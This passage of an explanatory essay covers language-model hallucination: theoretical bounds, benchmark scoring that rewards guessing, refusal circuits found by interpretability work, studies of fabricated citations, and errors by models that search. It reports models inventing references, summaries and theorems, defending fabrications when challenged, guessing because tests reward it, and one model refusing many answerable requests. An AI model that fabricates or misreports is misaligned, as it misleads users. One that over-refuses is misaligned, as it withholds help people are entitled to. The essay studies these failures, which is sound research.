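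The rate matters because it can be used to estimate how much the training text has missed, using a method that Alan Turing devised. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are singletons, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whom the text has not covered. The singletons are used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text, and the model may well have memorised the singletons themselves.

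*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a bound for a simplified world in which every question has one right answer, picked at random. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them singletons, the singleton rate is 0.2. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. Subtracting these from 0.2 shows that the model must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, if people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. A companion result shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about 20.1%, so the 20% estimate is nearly exact in this case.

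The usual summary, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations, holds only for very large samples. With one million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The 20% is also an illustration, not a measurement of any real training text. Kalai and his co-authors contrast this example with the capitals of countries, which every large training text repeats and models rarely get wrong.

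References fit the simplified world less well than birthdays do, because the words of a title depend on the subject, and a model can often infer a journal's volume from the year. The suffix of a DOI is closest to an arbitrary fact, which is consistent with the finding that models get DOIs right least often in the studies of citation errors described earlier.

### Why the bound leaves room for "I don't know"

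The theory's most important assumption is calibration. Several of its assumptions are unrealistic, but most of these make the bound conservative. Real training text contains errors, and a fact can be stated in many ways, so base models should make more errors than the theory requires.

A model could answer "I don't know" whenever a question concerns a person absent from its training text. In the example with 20% singletons, all of its output would lie above the threshold, since it gives high probabilities both to the dates it has memorised and to "I don't know". But about 20% of real text would lie below the threshold, because people state birthdays that the model lacks. So δ is about 0.2, the right-hand side of the bound falls to about zero, and the model need not make any errors. L measures how well a model imitates its training text, and this model does that poorly, but it is a better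 source for someone who wants a date.

Models that don't hallucinate are easy to build. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's web summary, which has the same title, says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

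Other theorists, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2024 and Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues in 2025, studied models that must produce new valid text instead of repeating what they have seen. They found that, for broad classes of languages, such a model either generates some invalid text or fails to cover the full range of valid text. This result is compatible with the example of the program with the database. That program never hallucinates because it attempts to answer so few questions, but people use chat models for questions that no one has put in a database.

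### Why tests reward a guess

Developers train base models further before releasing them, partly to stop them from inventing things, and this reduces errors but does not eliminate them. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chat models what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They accept both "I don't know" and "Production Guild of Great Britain" as answers.

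The second half of their theory attributes invented answers to how developers test models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance earns more on average than abstaining.

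Two models might each reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test that gives one point for a correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time, and gets eight of them right. It scores 68, although it has made 32 false statements and the first model has made none.

The preprint examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still place "I don't know" below an answer that contains some invention. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly every question and is wrong more than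 three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

The comparison supports the arithmetic, but it also counts against the simple view that benchmarks determine behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so a developer that wants fewer errors can evidently accept a worse score. The theory does not measure how many developers have refused to do so.

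The remedy that Kalai and his co-authors propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs t/(1−t). If the chance of being right is p, an answer is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so the guess with a 20% chance is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

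| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average value of a guess with a 20% chance | Average value of an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

At t = 0.75 the model that abstained would keep its 60 points, while the guesser would fall to 68 − 96 = −28.

The preprint misprints the penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.75 as 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. The *Nature* version correctly gives the penalty as 3.

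Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exam uses them, and the American SAT once did. A newer suggestion is that the developers of mainstream benchmarks should print the penalty beside each question. Earlier tests of hallucination often deducted points without telling the model. The *Nature* version calls a question with a stated rule an "open rubric". It also describes an alternative with the same best strategy, in which errors lose no points but an abstention earns t points.

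### Objections and tests

No single penalty for errors suits every use. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Without trying to calculate the true harm of each error, they argue that even a somewhat arbitrary penalty is fair if everyone can see it, because a model can then adapt to it.

The scoring is also crude, as the preprint acknowledges, because it sorts every response into right, wrong or "I don't know". The sample answer about the four-colour theorem, in which three of the ten claims are true, would count as one error, and so would an answer with nine true claims out of ten. The scheme also gives no credit for a partial answer such as "sometime in autumn", which is often the most useful answer an honest source can give.

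A more basic objection is that a model may follow the rule and still misjudge its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t and an abstention earns nothing. It warns that such a rule creates an incentive but cannot ensure that a model knows how likely it is to be right. If a model is wrong half the time when it is 90% confident, no threshold below 90% will stop those errors.

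The *Nature* article reports a test of the proposal on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions in two ways. In the first, it simply answered. In the second, it wrote two independent answers and abstained if it judged that they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the second method reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included a rule, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, the second method scored better for every model at every penalty.

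When the penalty was zero, the models were instructed never to abstain, so the researchers changed the second method to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The comparison at that penalty therefore shows that a second attempt helps, but it does not test abstention.

In their simple answers, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues found that all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. Stating the penalty changes which method scores best in a comparison, but it does not make an existing model cautious.

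Other tests had similar results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gradually raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models kept answering even as their average scores fell below zero. The losses were worst on hard benchmarks, where the models were least certain. Explicitly instructing the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain did not help. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used a prompt that told 11 leading models they would lose 100 points for a wrong answer. With that penalty, answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 100/101, or about 99%.

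The penalty may have so little effect because a model has no usable estimate of its chances, or because it has one but answers even when the estimate is too low. The second explanation looks better for one model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, without giving it a threshold. The error rate fell steadily as the model's measured confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across 14 bands of confidence. Confidence also predicted when the model would abstain. Over 1,000 trials, the model was as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of about 39%. Answering only above that level would be the best policy for an exam that deducts about 0.63 points for an error. An error surely does more harm than that to someone copying a reference into a paper.

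*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes an experiment that can separate the two explanations in other open models. In one condition, the prompt supplies a candidate answer and the probability that it is correct, and the model only has to decide whether to give the answer or abstain. Because the model doesn't have to estimate the probability itself, any remaining mistake is in applying the rule. The experiment also tests several wordings of the same 75% threshold, since a model that understands the rule should behave the same way under each. As the title implies, a model that abstains more often when told to may still not abstain at the right point.

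If prompts alone are too weak, developers could train models to obey a stated threshold, but researchers disagree about whether one model can learn to obey every threshold. The preprint suggests that a single model may be best at all of them if the question states which one applies. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two reasons for doubt. One team put randomly chosen thresholds into its training questions and reported that the model struggled to learn a consistent strategy, which the team blamed on the noise from mixing such different targets. Another group argued that a model has too little capacity to serve every penalty at once. The 2026 paper nevertheless aims to train one model for any target. This matters to users because a student looking for ideas and a lawyer checking a precedent may well be using the same model.

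### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

Arithmetic explains why guessing is rewarded, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from "features", internal units that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a rhyme. They traced which features contributed to an answer, then strengthened or weakened those features in the real model to see whether the answer changed.

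Researchers tested a model with a name it did not recognise. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, it continued with "pickleball". It apologised when they asked the question in a chat, and said it could find no definite record of such a person. The plain text brings out the behaviour of a base model, which names a sport because a sport usually comes next, while the apology comes from later training.

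The apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the researchers asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead, features associated with known people and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

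Two interventions support this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them during the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical", as if the model no longer had an answer.

The same mechanism can produce a false citation. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The reference is corrupted, but it is a sensible guess because he works in the same field. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of the research team whose name is less familiar.

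For Karpathy, some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. The model had apparently recognised the name but lacked the fact that the question asked for. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, the model eventually declined to answer. When they strengthened the same features for Batson, the model invented an answer. Once the "can't answer" group is suppressed, the model generates plausible text as it ordinarily would.

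If this extends from people to topics, as Lindsey and colleagues suppose, the question about the four-colour theorem is risky. The theorem is among the most famous in mathematics, so a model will certainly recognise it, but a recent article about it may be missing from the model's training text. A question about an obscure theorem could be safer in this respect, because nothing familiar would suppress the refusal. However, a model also has less to draw on for obscure subjects, so that guess should be tested against measured error rates.

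The evidence has limits, which the paper acknowledges. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples are successes. Changing the model's answers often required interventions much stronger than any naturally occurring activity. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The account therefore probably captures one real mechanism in one model, with other parts still missing.

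In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the decision to answer or abstain in a wider range of models, testing ten small open models from five families. The questions included some with no definite answer and some whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers compared the scores of the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention, such as the beginning of "Don't know". The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

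The models' preference for answering over abstaining was usually weaker for unanswerable questions, so they partly distinguished these from answerable questions. Even so, they favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The researchers traced the decision to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components that favour answering act in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the result. Even amplifying the later components a thousandfold left most of the wrong decisions to answer unchanged.

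This order seems to conflict with the account of Claude, in which declining is the default. The reason may be that companies train their models differently, or that the studies asked different kinds of questions. A model can detect an unfamiliar name at once, but it needs some processing to detect that a passage lacks a piece of information. The most direct comparison would be to ask about many obscure references, which neither study did.

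Nguyen and colleagues call the problem a failure of control rather than knowledge. The theory of singletons holds that the model invents because it lacks a fact, and they add that the model also has a signal that it lacks the fact but answers anyway. They trained a small additional program to decide whether the model should answer, based on the activity of the components they had found. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the model's own scores, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

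## How often it happens, by model, subject and wording of the question

Researchers usually measure how often models invent information by asking them for references, which anyone can look up. They search for each one and calculate the percentage that match no real work. Published results range from 7% to 98%. Some models invent far more than others, but the results also depend on what the researchers asked for, what they counted as an error and whether the model could search the web.

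### A baseline from 2023

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers in April 2023. The papers covered subjects typical of first-year university essays, such as the effects of Brexit and the original purpose of Stonehenge. Walters and Wilder prompted the models to act as an academic researcher and cite at least five scholarly works in each paper. The 84 papers contained 636 references. They counted a cited work as real if they found one with the same or nearly the same title and authors, so a real article listed under the wrong journal counted as a corrupted reference. Before calling a reference fabricated, they browsed the cited journal issue.

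By this definition, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, so about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of substantive errors.

GPT-4 invented 8% of the books it cited, 18% of the articles and 70% of the book chapters, although it cited only 23 chapters. Nearly all the citations to invented articles named a real journal, so checking only that the journal existed would rarely have exposed them.

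Walters and Wilder also collected six earlier studies, in which the rate of invented references ranged from 17% to 94%. The highest rate came from a test of 18 references in geography. The two models Walters and Wilder tested are long out of date, but later experiments have largely kept their study's design.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Counts of fabricated references suggest that obscure subjects are riskier than famous ones, although the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that the opposite might be true.

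Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared three mental disorders that differ in how much people have written about them. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for a general literature review of each disorder and a specialised one on its digital treatments, each with at least 20 references. Their definition of a fabricated reference was almost the same as Walters and Wilder's.

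| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 fabricated (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Overall, 35 of the 176 references (19.9%) did not exist. Depression, by far the best-known of the three disorders, had the lowest rate in both kinds of review. The evidence on specialised prompts is weaker. They produced a higher rate of fabricated references overall, 24% against 17%, but chance could explain that gap, and for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher rate. Each cell of the table also rests on a single answer. Eleven fabricated references in one answer are not eleven independent events, since a model that has fabricated one reference may well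 fabricate more.

According to the article's summary, nearly two thirds of the references were fabricated or inaccurate, but its counts of 35 fabricated references and 64 with errors give 56%.

A much larger audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), found a similar pattern across academic fields. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten commercial models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. The share that failed his check was 27% in language processing and AI, 39% in biomedicine, 42% in climate and environmental science and 50% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the gap between AI and structural engineering to training text, which contains less structural engineering research because that field publishes mainly in subscription journals, while AI researchers publish much of their work openly online. The models also favoured famous papers. The typical confirmed reference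 had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in these fields.

These results do not refute the account of Claude, because a prompt that demands 8 or 20 references makes a model less likely to decline. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight, so a model that could name only five such papers had to break one of the two rules.

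### Why published rates differ so much

The choice of model alone can account for almost the whole range of failure rates. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and checked all 375,440 in the same way. Failure rates ranged from 14% to 95%. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found a range from 10% to 98%. Model size was one reason, because whenever they tested several sizes from one developer, the smallest model had the lowest share of references that led to a real paper. For example, the share was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick.

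Newer models do not always have lower rates. In Naser's audit, OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Naser suggests changes in training data or in later training as possible causes, but his data do not show which is responsible.

Most of these experiments test what a model can produce from memory, without web search. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, left search available, as it would be for an ordinary user, and asked 70 questions about orthopaedic treatment five times each. Of the 2,736 references, 7.1% were fabricated, the lowest rate among these studies, although fewer than half were correct in every detail. They did not record when ChatGPT searched, so it is unclear how much search contributed to the lower rate.

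The definition of a hallucinated reference matters just as much. Naser's program gave each reference a score out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. A reference with the right authors, the wrong year and a title missing a quarter of its words would score 45 + 20 + 0 = 65 and count as hallucinated, whereas Walters and Wilder would probably call it a real work with errors. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored from 65 to 79, and it classified 71 as genuine. Counting all references in that score range as real gives a better estimate of fabrication, lowering the range across models from 11–57% to 9–24% and the average from 42% to 17%.

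Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, added a category for unclear cases instead of using a single cut-off. With their basic prompt, their program classified 38% of the references from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as real, 16% as fabricated and 46% as unresolved. It would be fair to report either that the program found 16% to be fabricated or that it could not confirm 62%. People then checked 35 unresolved references from all the models by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 were still unclear. If Sonnet's unresolved references were similar, about 37% of all its references were fabricated.

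Some studies also use "hallucination" for any error. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. They report a hallucination rate of 69% for GPT-5.3, but this includes misspelt names and wrong page numbers; 27% of its references did not exist.

| Study | Models | A reference counts as fabricated if | Rate |
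|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | No real work has a similar title and authors | 55%, 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | No real work has a similar title and authors | 20% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models | No title found is more than 90% similar | 14–95% |
| Naser | 10 models | Its score is below 80 (or below 65) | 11–57% (9–24%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 models, basic prompt | Its score is below 60 out of 100 | 16–44%, plus 46–56% unresolved |
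| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | Two experts cannot find it | 27%, 8%, 50% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, search available | It does not exist or is not in PubMed | 7% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models | Four indexes have no matching title | 10–98% |

Readers need the other columns to interpret any of these percentages. For instance, the table doesn't show that DeepSeek is better than GPT-5.3 in general, because Seifi and Seyfi collected only 100 references from each model, all in one medical specialty.

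### Requests for recent work and for more references

The question about the four-colour theorem asks what has changed recently, and that word alone makes a wrong answer more likely. Naser asked for the most important papers on a topic in one set of prompts, and for significant recent advances from 2020 to 2025 in another. The rate was 55.0% for the important papers and 74.1% for the recent ones. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Both rates are well above the audit's average of 42%, so they presumably exclude another set of prompts, in which the models only had to choose papers from a supplied list.

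Zhao and colleagues tested the same effect more strictly. They gave four models 144 questions, such as what evidence supports a certain claim, from six academic areas under five sets of instructions. The basic prompt required a paragraph with five references. The second allowed only publications from a particular period, typically the five years up to 2025. The third required a survey of several approaches with eight references. The fourth told the model not to claim access to its training documents, but this made little difference. The fifth combined all the restrictions. The table gives the share of references that the program could match to a real work.

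| Model | Basic prompt | Recent years only | Survey | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The models almost always followed the instruction about dates. At most 2.7% of the references fell outside the required years, even when hardly any of the references existed. A model can follow this instruction by writing a suitable year, whether or not the paper exists, so a user who asked for recent papers would see nothing suspicious in the dates.

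Some recent papers were published after the cutoff date of a model's training text, and the details of the others rarely recur in that text. Databases take time to list new work, so gaps in them might explain part of the drop, but they are unlikely to explain all of it over a period of about five years.

The survey prompt, which asked for more references, improved Claude Sonnet's references but made Qwen's much worse. Sonnet may have improved because a survey calls for well-known papers and the model had learnt enough of them.

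For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references automatically. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. When the prompt set no such requirements, the documents more often contained unsupported claims about concepts. The sample is small, but the finding is plausible, and users who do not demand references may get unsupported claims instead of invented references.

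In his control condition, Naser told the ten models not to cite any papers or authors, and they answered 3,030 prompts without producing a formal reference. He concludes that models invent references only because users ask for them. The result shows that the models can follow an instruction not to cite, but it doesn't show how often they add references when the prompt neither requests nor forbids them.

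The four-colour question asks for recent news and does not mention references. The results on recent work therefore apply to it, and Davis and Mahmoud's finding suggests that the first answer is more likely to contain invented facts than invented references. That could change if the user asks for a source.

### Questions that assume something false

An early ChatGPT transcript, *Two very different experiences with ChatGPT*, shows how an invented fact can acquire a reference in this way. The user asked ChatGPT to explain "Nash's newsvendor impossibility theorem", a name he had made up. The real newsvendor problem is how much of a perishable product a shop should order when demand is uncertain. ChatGPT explained that, according to the theorem, nobody can optimise both the order quantity and the expected profit. This is nonsense, since the problem is to find the order quantity with the highest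 expected profit.

When the user asked where Nash had published the theorem, ChatGPT cited "The Bargaining Problem", in *Econometrica*, 1955. Nash did write an article with that title for that journal, but it appeared in 1950 and is about bargaining. The reference is both corrupted and an unsupported citation. In response to further questions, ChatGPT listed scholars supposedly influenced by the theorem, including a "Lloyd Shapoor". One reader recognised the name as a probable blend of Lloyd Shapley, an economist, and V. K. Kapoor, who wrote a textbook on operations research. When the user finally wrote that a friend had told him the theorem was made up, ChatGPT replied that the friend was incorrect.

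The same user had also asked how the inhabitants of Cuba reacted when the Vikings landed there, and ChatGPT answered that there was no evidence of such a landing. It also rejected an invented clause of the Cuban constitution, so it could correct some false premises. The phrase about Nash may have been harder because its words all belong to the same area of economics, while Vikings and Cuba are rarely mentioned together.

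For *Examples of Prompts that Make GPT-4 Output Falsehoods*, Casper and Bailey (2023) deliberately looked for prompts that led the May 2023 version of GPT-4 to give false answers, and collected 104 in 18 categories. In one, the user asks for the shortest walk through four corridors that form a square and tells the model to use "Diestel's theorem". The user adds that the theorem is relevant and that this is not a trick question, although the problem can be solved by counting. In another, the user asks for a proof of a standard fact about probability distributions from a rule that has little to do with it.

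Mathematics was among the easiest areas in which to find prompts that led GPT-4 to defend a false claim. In other subjects, its answers more often expressed uncertainty or a lack of knowledge. Casper and Bailey report that GPT-4 was most likely to defend a false claim when it had some information about the subject but too little to recognise the error. It usually refuted obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, and declined to comment on very obscure ones. Their collection gives no error rate because they kept only the prompts that succeeded. OpenAI's updates also fixed one whole category while they were working on it.

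The middle zone may reconcile the account of Claude with the counts of fabricated references. A very obscure subject can be safer than a moderately familiar one when the model is free to decline, but obscure subjects are worse when the prompt demands references, because the model has to fill the list.

Later researchers have built standard tests from questions with false presuppositions. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces the scoring instructions for one of them. A second model receives the question, its false presupposition, the correct information and the answer. It awards 1 if the answer challenges the presupposition, even implicitly, and 0 if the answer continues as if it were true. The constructed answer about the four-colour theorem, which begins with "Yes", would score 0. An answer that called the theorem unchanged and then cited a fabricated article would still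 score 1, because such tests check only how the answer handles the presupposition.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions, in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. "Has anything changed about the four-colour theorem?" assumes almost nothing, while "What has recently changed?" assumes that something has. "Why did mathematicians extend it to countries with detached territories?" states a specific falsehood and asks only for the reason. If the finding carries over to mathematics, the last question would be the most likely to lead a model to agree with a false claim. It also seems to fall into Casper and Bailey's middle zone, because the claim sounds technical and few texts deny it.

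*BrokenMath* (2025) tests the mathematical case most directly, by asking models to prove false statements. It also cites earlier work reporting that models often write convincing but flawed proofs even of true statements. The test would apply if the user asked for a proof that four colours are enough for countries with detached territories. It is less relevant to a request for news, where recent facts matter more than correct reasoning.

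Training a model to challenge more questions can make its answers worse. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that weak checking of presuppositions degrades performance on general questions. Suppose a user asks how four-colouring became faster in 2026. The presupposition is true, but a model whose training text ends in 2025 might reject it and say that quadratic time is still the best known.

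### Errors and refusals in models of 2026

A model can have a low rate of fabricated references because it knows many real papers or because it often declines to answer. In a study that appeared in September 2026, Topaz and colleagues count refusals separately from fabrications. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical articles and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. The newest model dated from May 2026. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that did not exist and 1.7% were refusals. For the five models released in 2026, the fabrication rate was 35.3%.

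The passages may have been harder than average. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that had reached print, so some of those passages may have had no suitable source. The models rarely reproduced the published fabrication and usually invented a different one.

References to real papers often had wrong details. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and its DOI or PubMed number led to that paper. Among verifiable references, the journal was right in 97% of cases and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus got every field right in 54.6% of its responses and Sonnet in only 19.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5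 did so in 48.1%.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) likewise found that authors were the least accurate field in a test on 50 computer science topics. Other studies, including Linardon and colleagues', found the most errors in DOIs. These results differ partly because the studies score citations differently. Topaz and colleagues leave references without a working identifier out of the comparison, and they count a list of authors as wrong if a single name is out of place.

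Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer in 52.1% of responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%. The other 24 models rarely declined. Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but the rate was 21.3% among the questions it answered. Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered, fabricated something in 13.0% of responses.

These numbers suggest that Opus 4.8 was poor at choosing when to abstain. At most 37.7% of its responses named a real paper, about half the share for Opus 4.6. Unless it had learnt far fewer papers than Opus 4.6, it must have declined many requests that it could have answered correctly, while still inventing a fifth of its answers.

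Whether so much caution is worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized, as in the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues propose. In 100 requests, Opus 4.8 would give about 38 real papers and 10 fabricated ones, and Sonnet 4.5 about 85 real and 13 fabricated. If each real paper earns one point and a refusal earns none, Opus 4.8 scores higher only when the penalty for a fabricated reference is more than about 17 points. This estimate is rough because the margin of error for Opus 4.8's fabrication rate, 6.3% to 14.4%, includes Sonnet 4.5's rate. Sonnet 4.5 is clearly more useful for a student who will look up every title anyway. A lawyer who might file a reference unchecked could reasonably set the penalty above 17, but checking the reference would be better.

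## What changes when the model can search

The models in Topaz and colleagues' test had to supply references from memory. A model with web search can look up a title before citing it and find work that appeared after its training ended. This removes the main reason models invent papers, but they can still make other errors, most of which are harder to notice than a paper that doesn't exist.

### From the query to the reference

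Suppose a user asks what has recently changed about the four-colour theorem, and the model has a search tool. The model first decides whether to search. If it searches, it writes a query, perhaps "four-colour theorem new result 2026", and a separate program sends this to a search engine and returns a list of pages with short extracts. The model requests some of the pages in full, and the program adds their text to the conversation. The model still predicts one token at a time, but its predictions now also depend on the documents. It selects passages, writes claims and attaches references.

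This procedure doesn't force the answer to agree with the documents. The text of a page makes the words on it more likely to appear in the answer, but what the model learnt in training still influences what it writes.

First, a model that can search may not do so. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that GPT-5, when asked for references to specific papers, didn't use its search tool for 12.2% of the famous ones. This did little harm, since 85.1% of the details it wrote without searching were correct. It would do more harm with the four-colour question, where a model that relied on its memory could miss the results of 2026.

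Another problem arises when the program cannot open a page. Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* describes a case from 2024. Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to one of his articles and asked for a summary. The Verge blocks ChatGPT's browser through its robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors a site does not want. ChatGPT should have replied that it could not read the page, but it made up a summary full of false details.

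Academic publishers block many automated programs from their websites. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used a program to visit the web addresses that three models had cited in answers to specialists' questions. Depending on the model, between 6.6% and 17.0% of the addresses blocked the program, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. The models' own browsers may have had better access, but research questions are more likely than most to lead to a blocked page.

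Even if the pages open, the model may choose a poor one. A search for news of the four-colour theorem could return Jackson and Richmond's preprint or the inaccurate Popular Science article. Either would let the model cite a real document in support of a false statement.

A good source can still mislead a model that sees only an extract. For example, a source might present Kempe's argument as a proof, then explain in the next paragraph that Heawood refuted it. A model that saw only the first paragraph could report it accurately and still be badly wrong. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026) found that extracts had lost necessary context in 3.8% of cases in one system and 6.4% in another.

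Finally, the model has to write the reference. It may have found the article's title and authors but not the volume number, and it can always supply a plausible one from memory.

### The right paper with the wrong details

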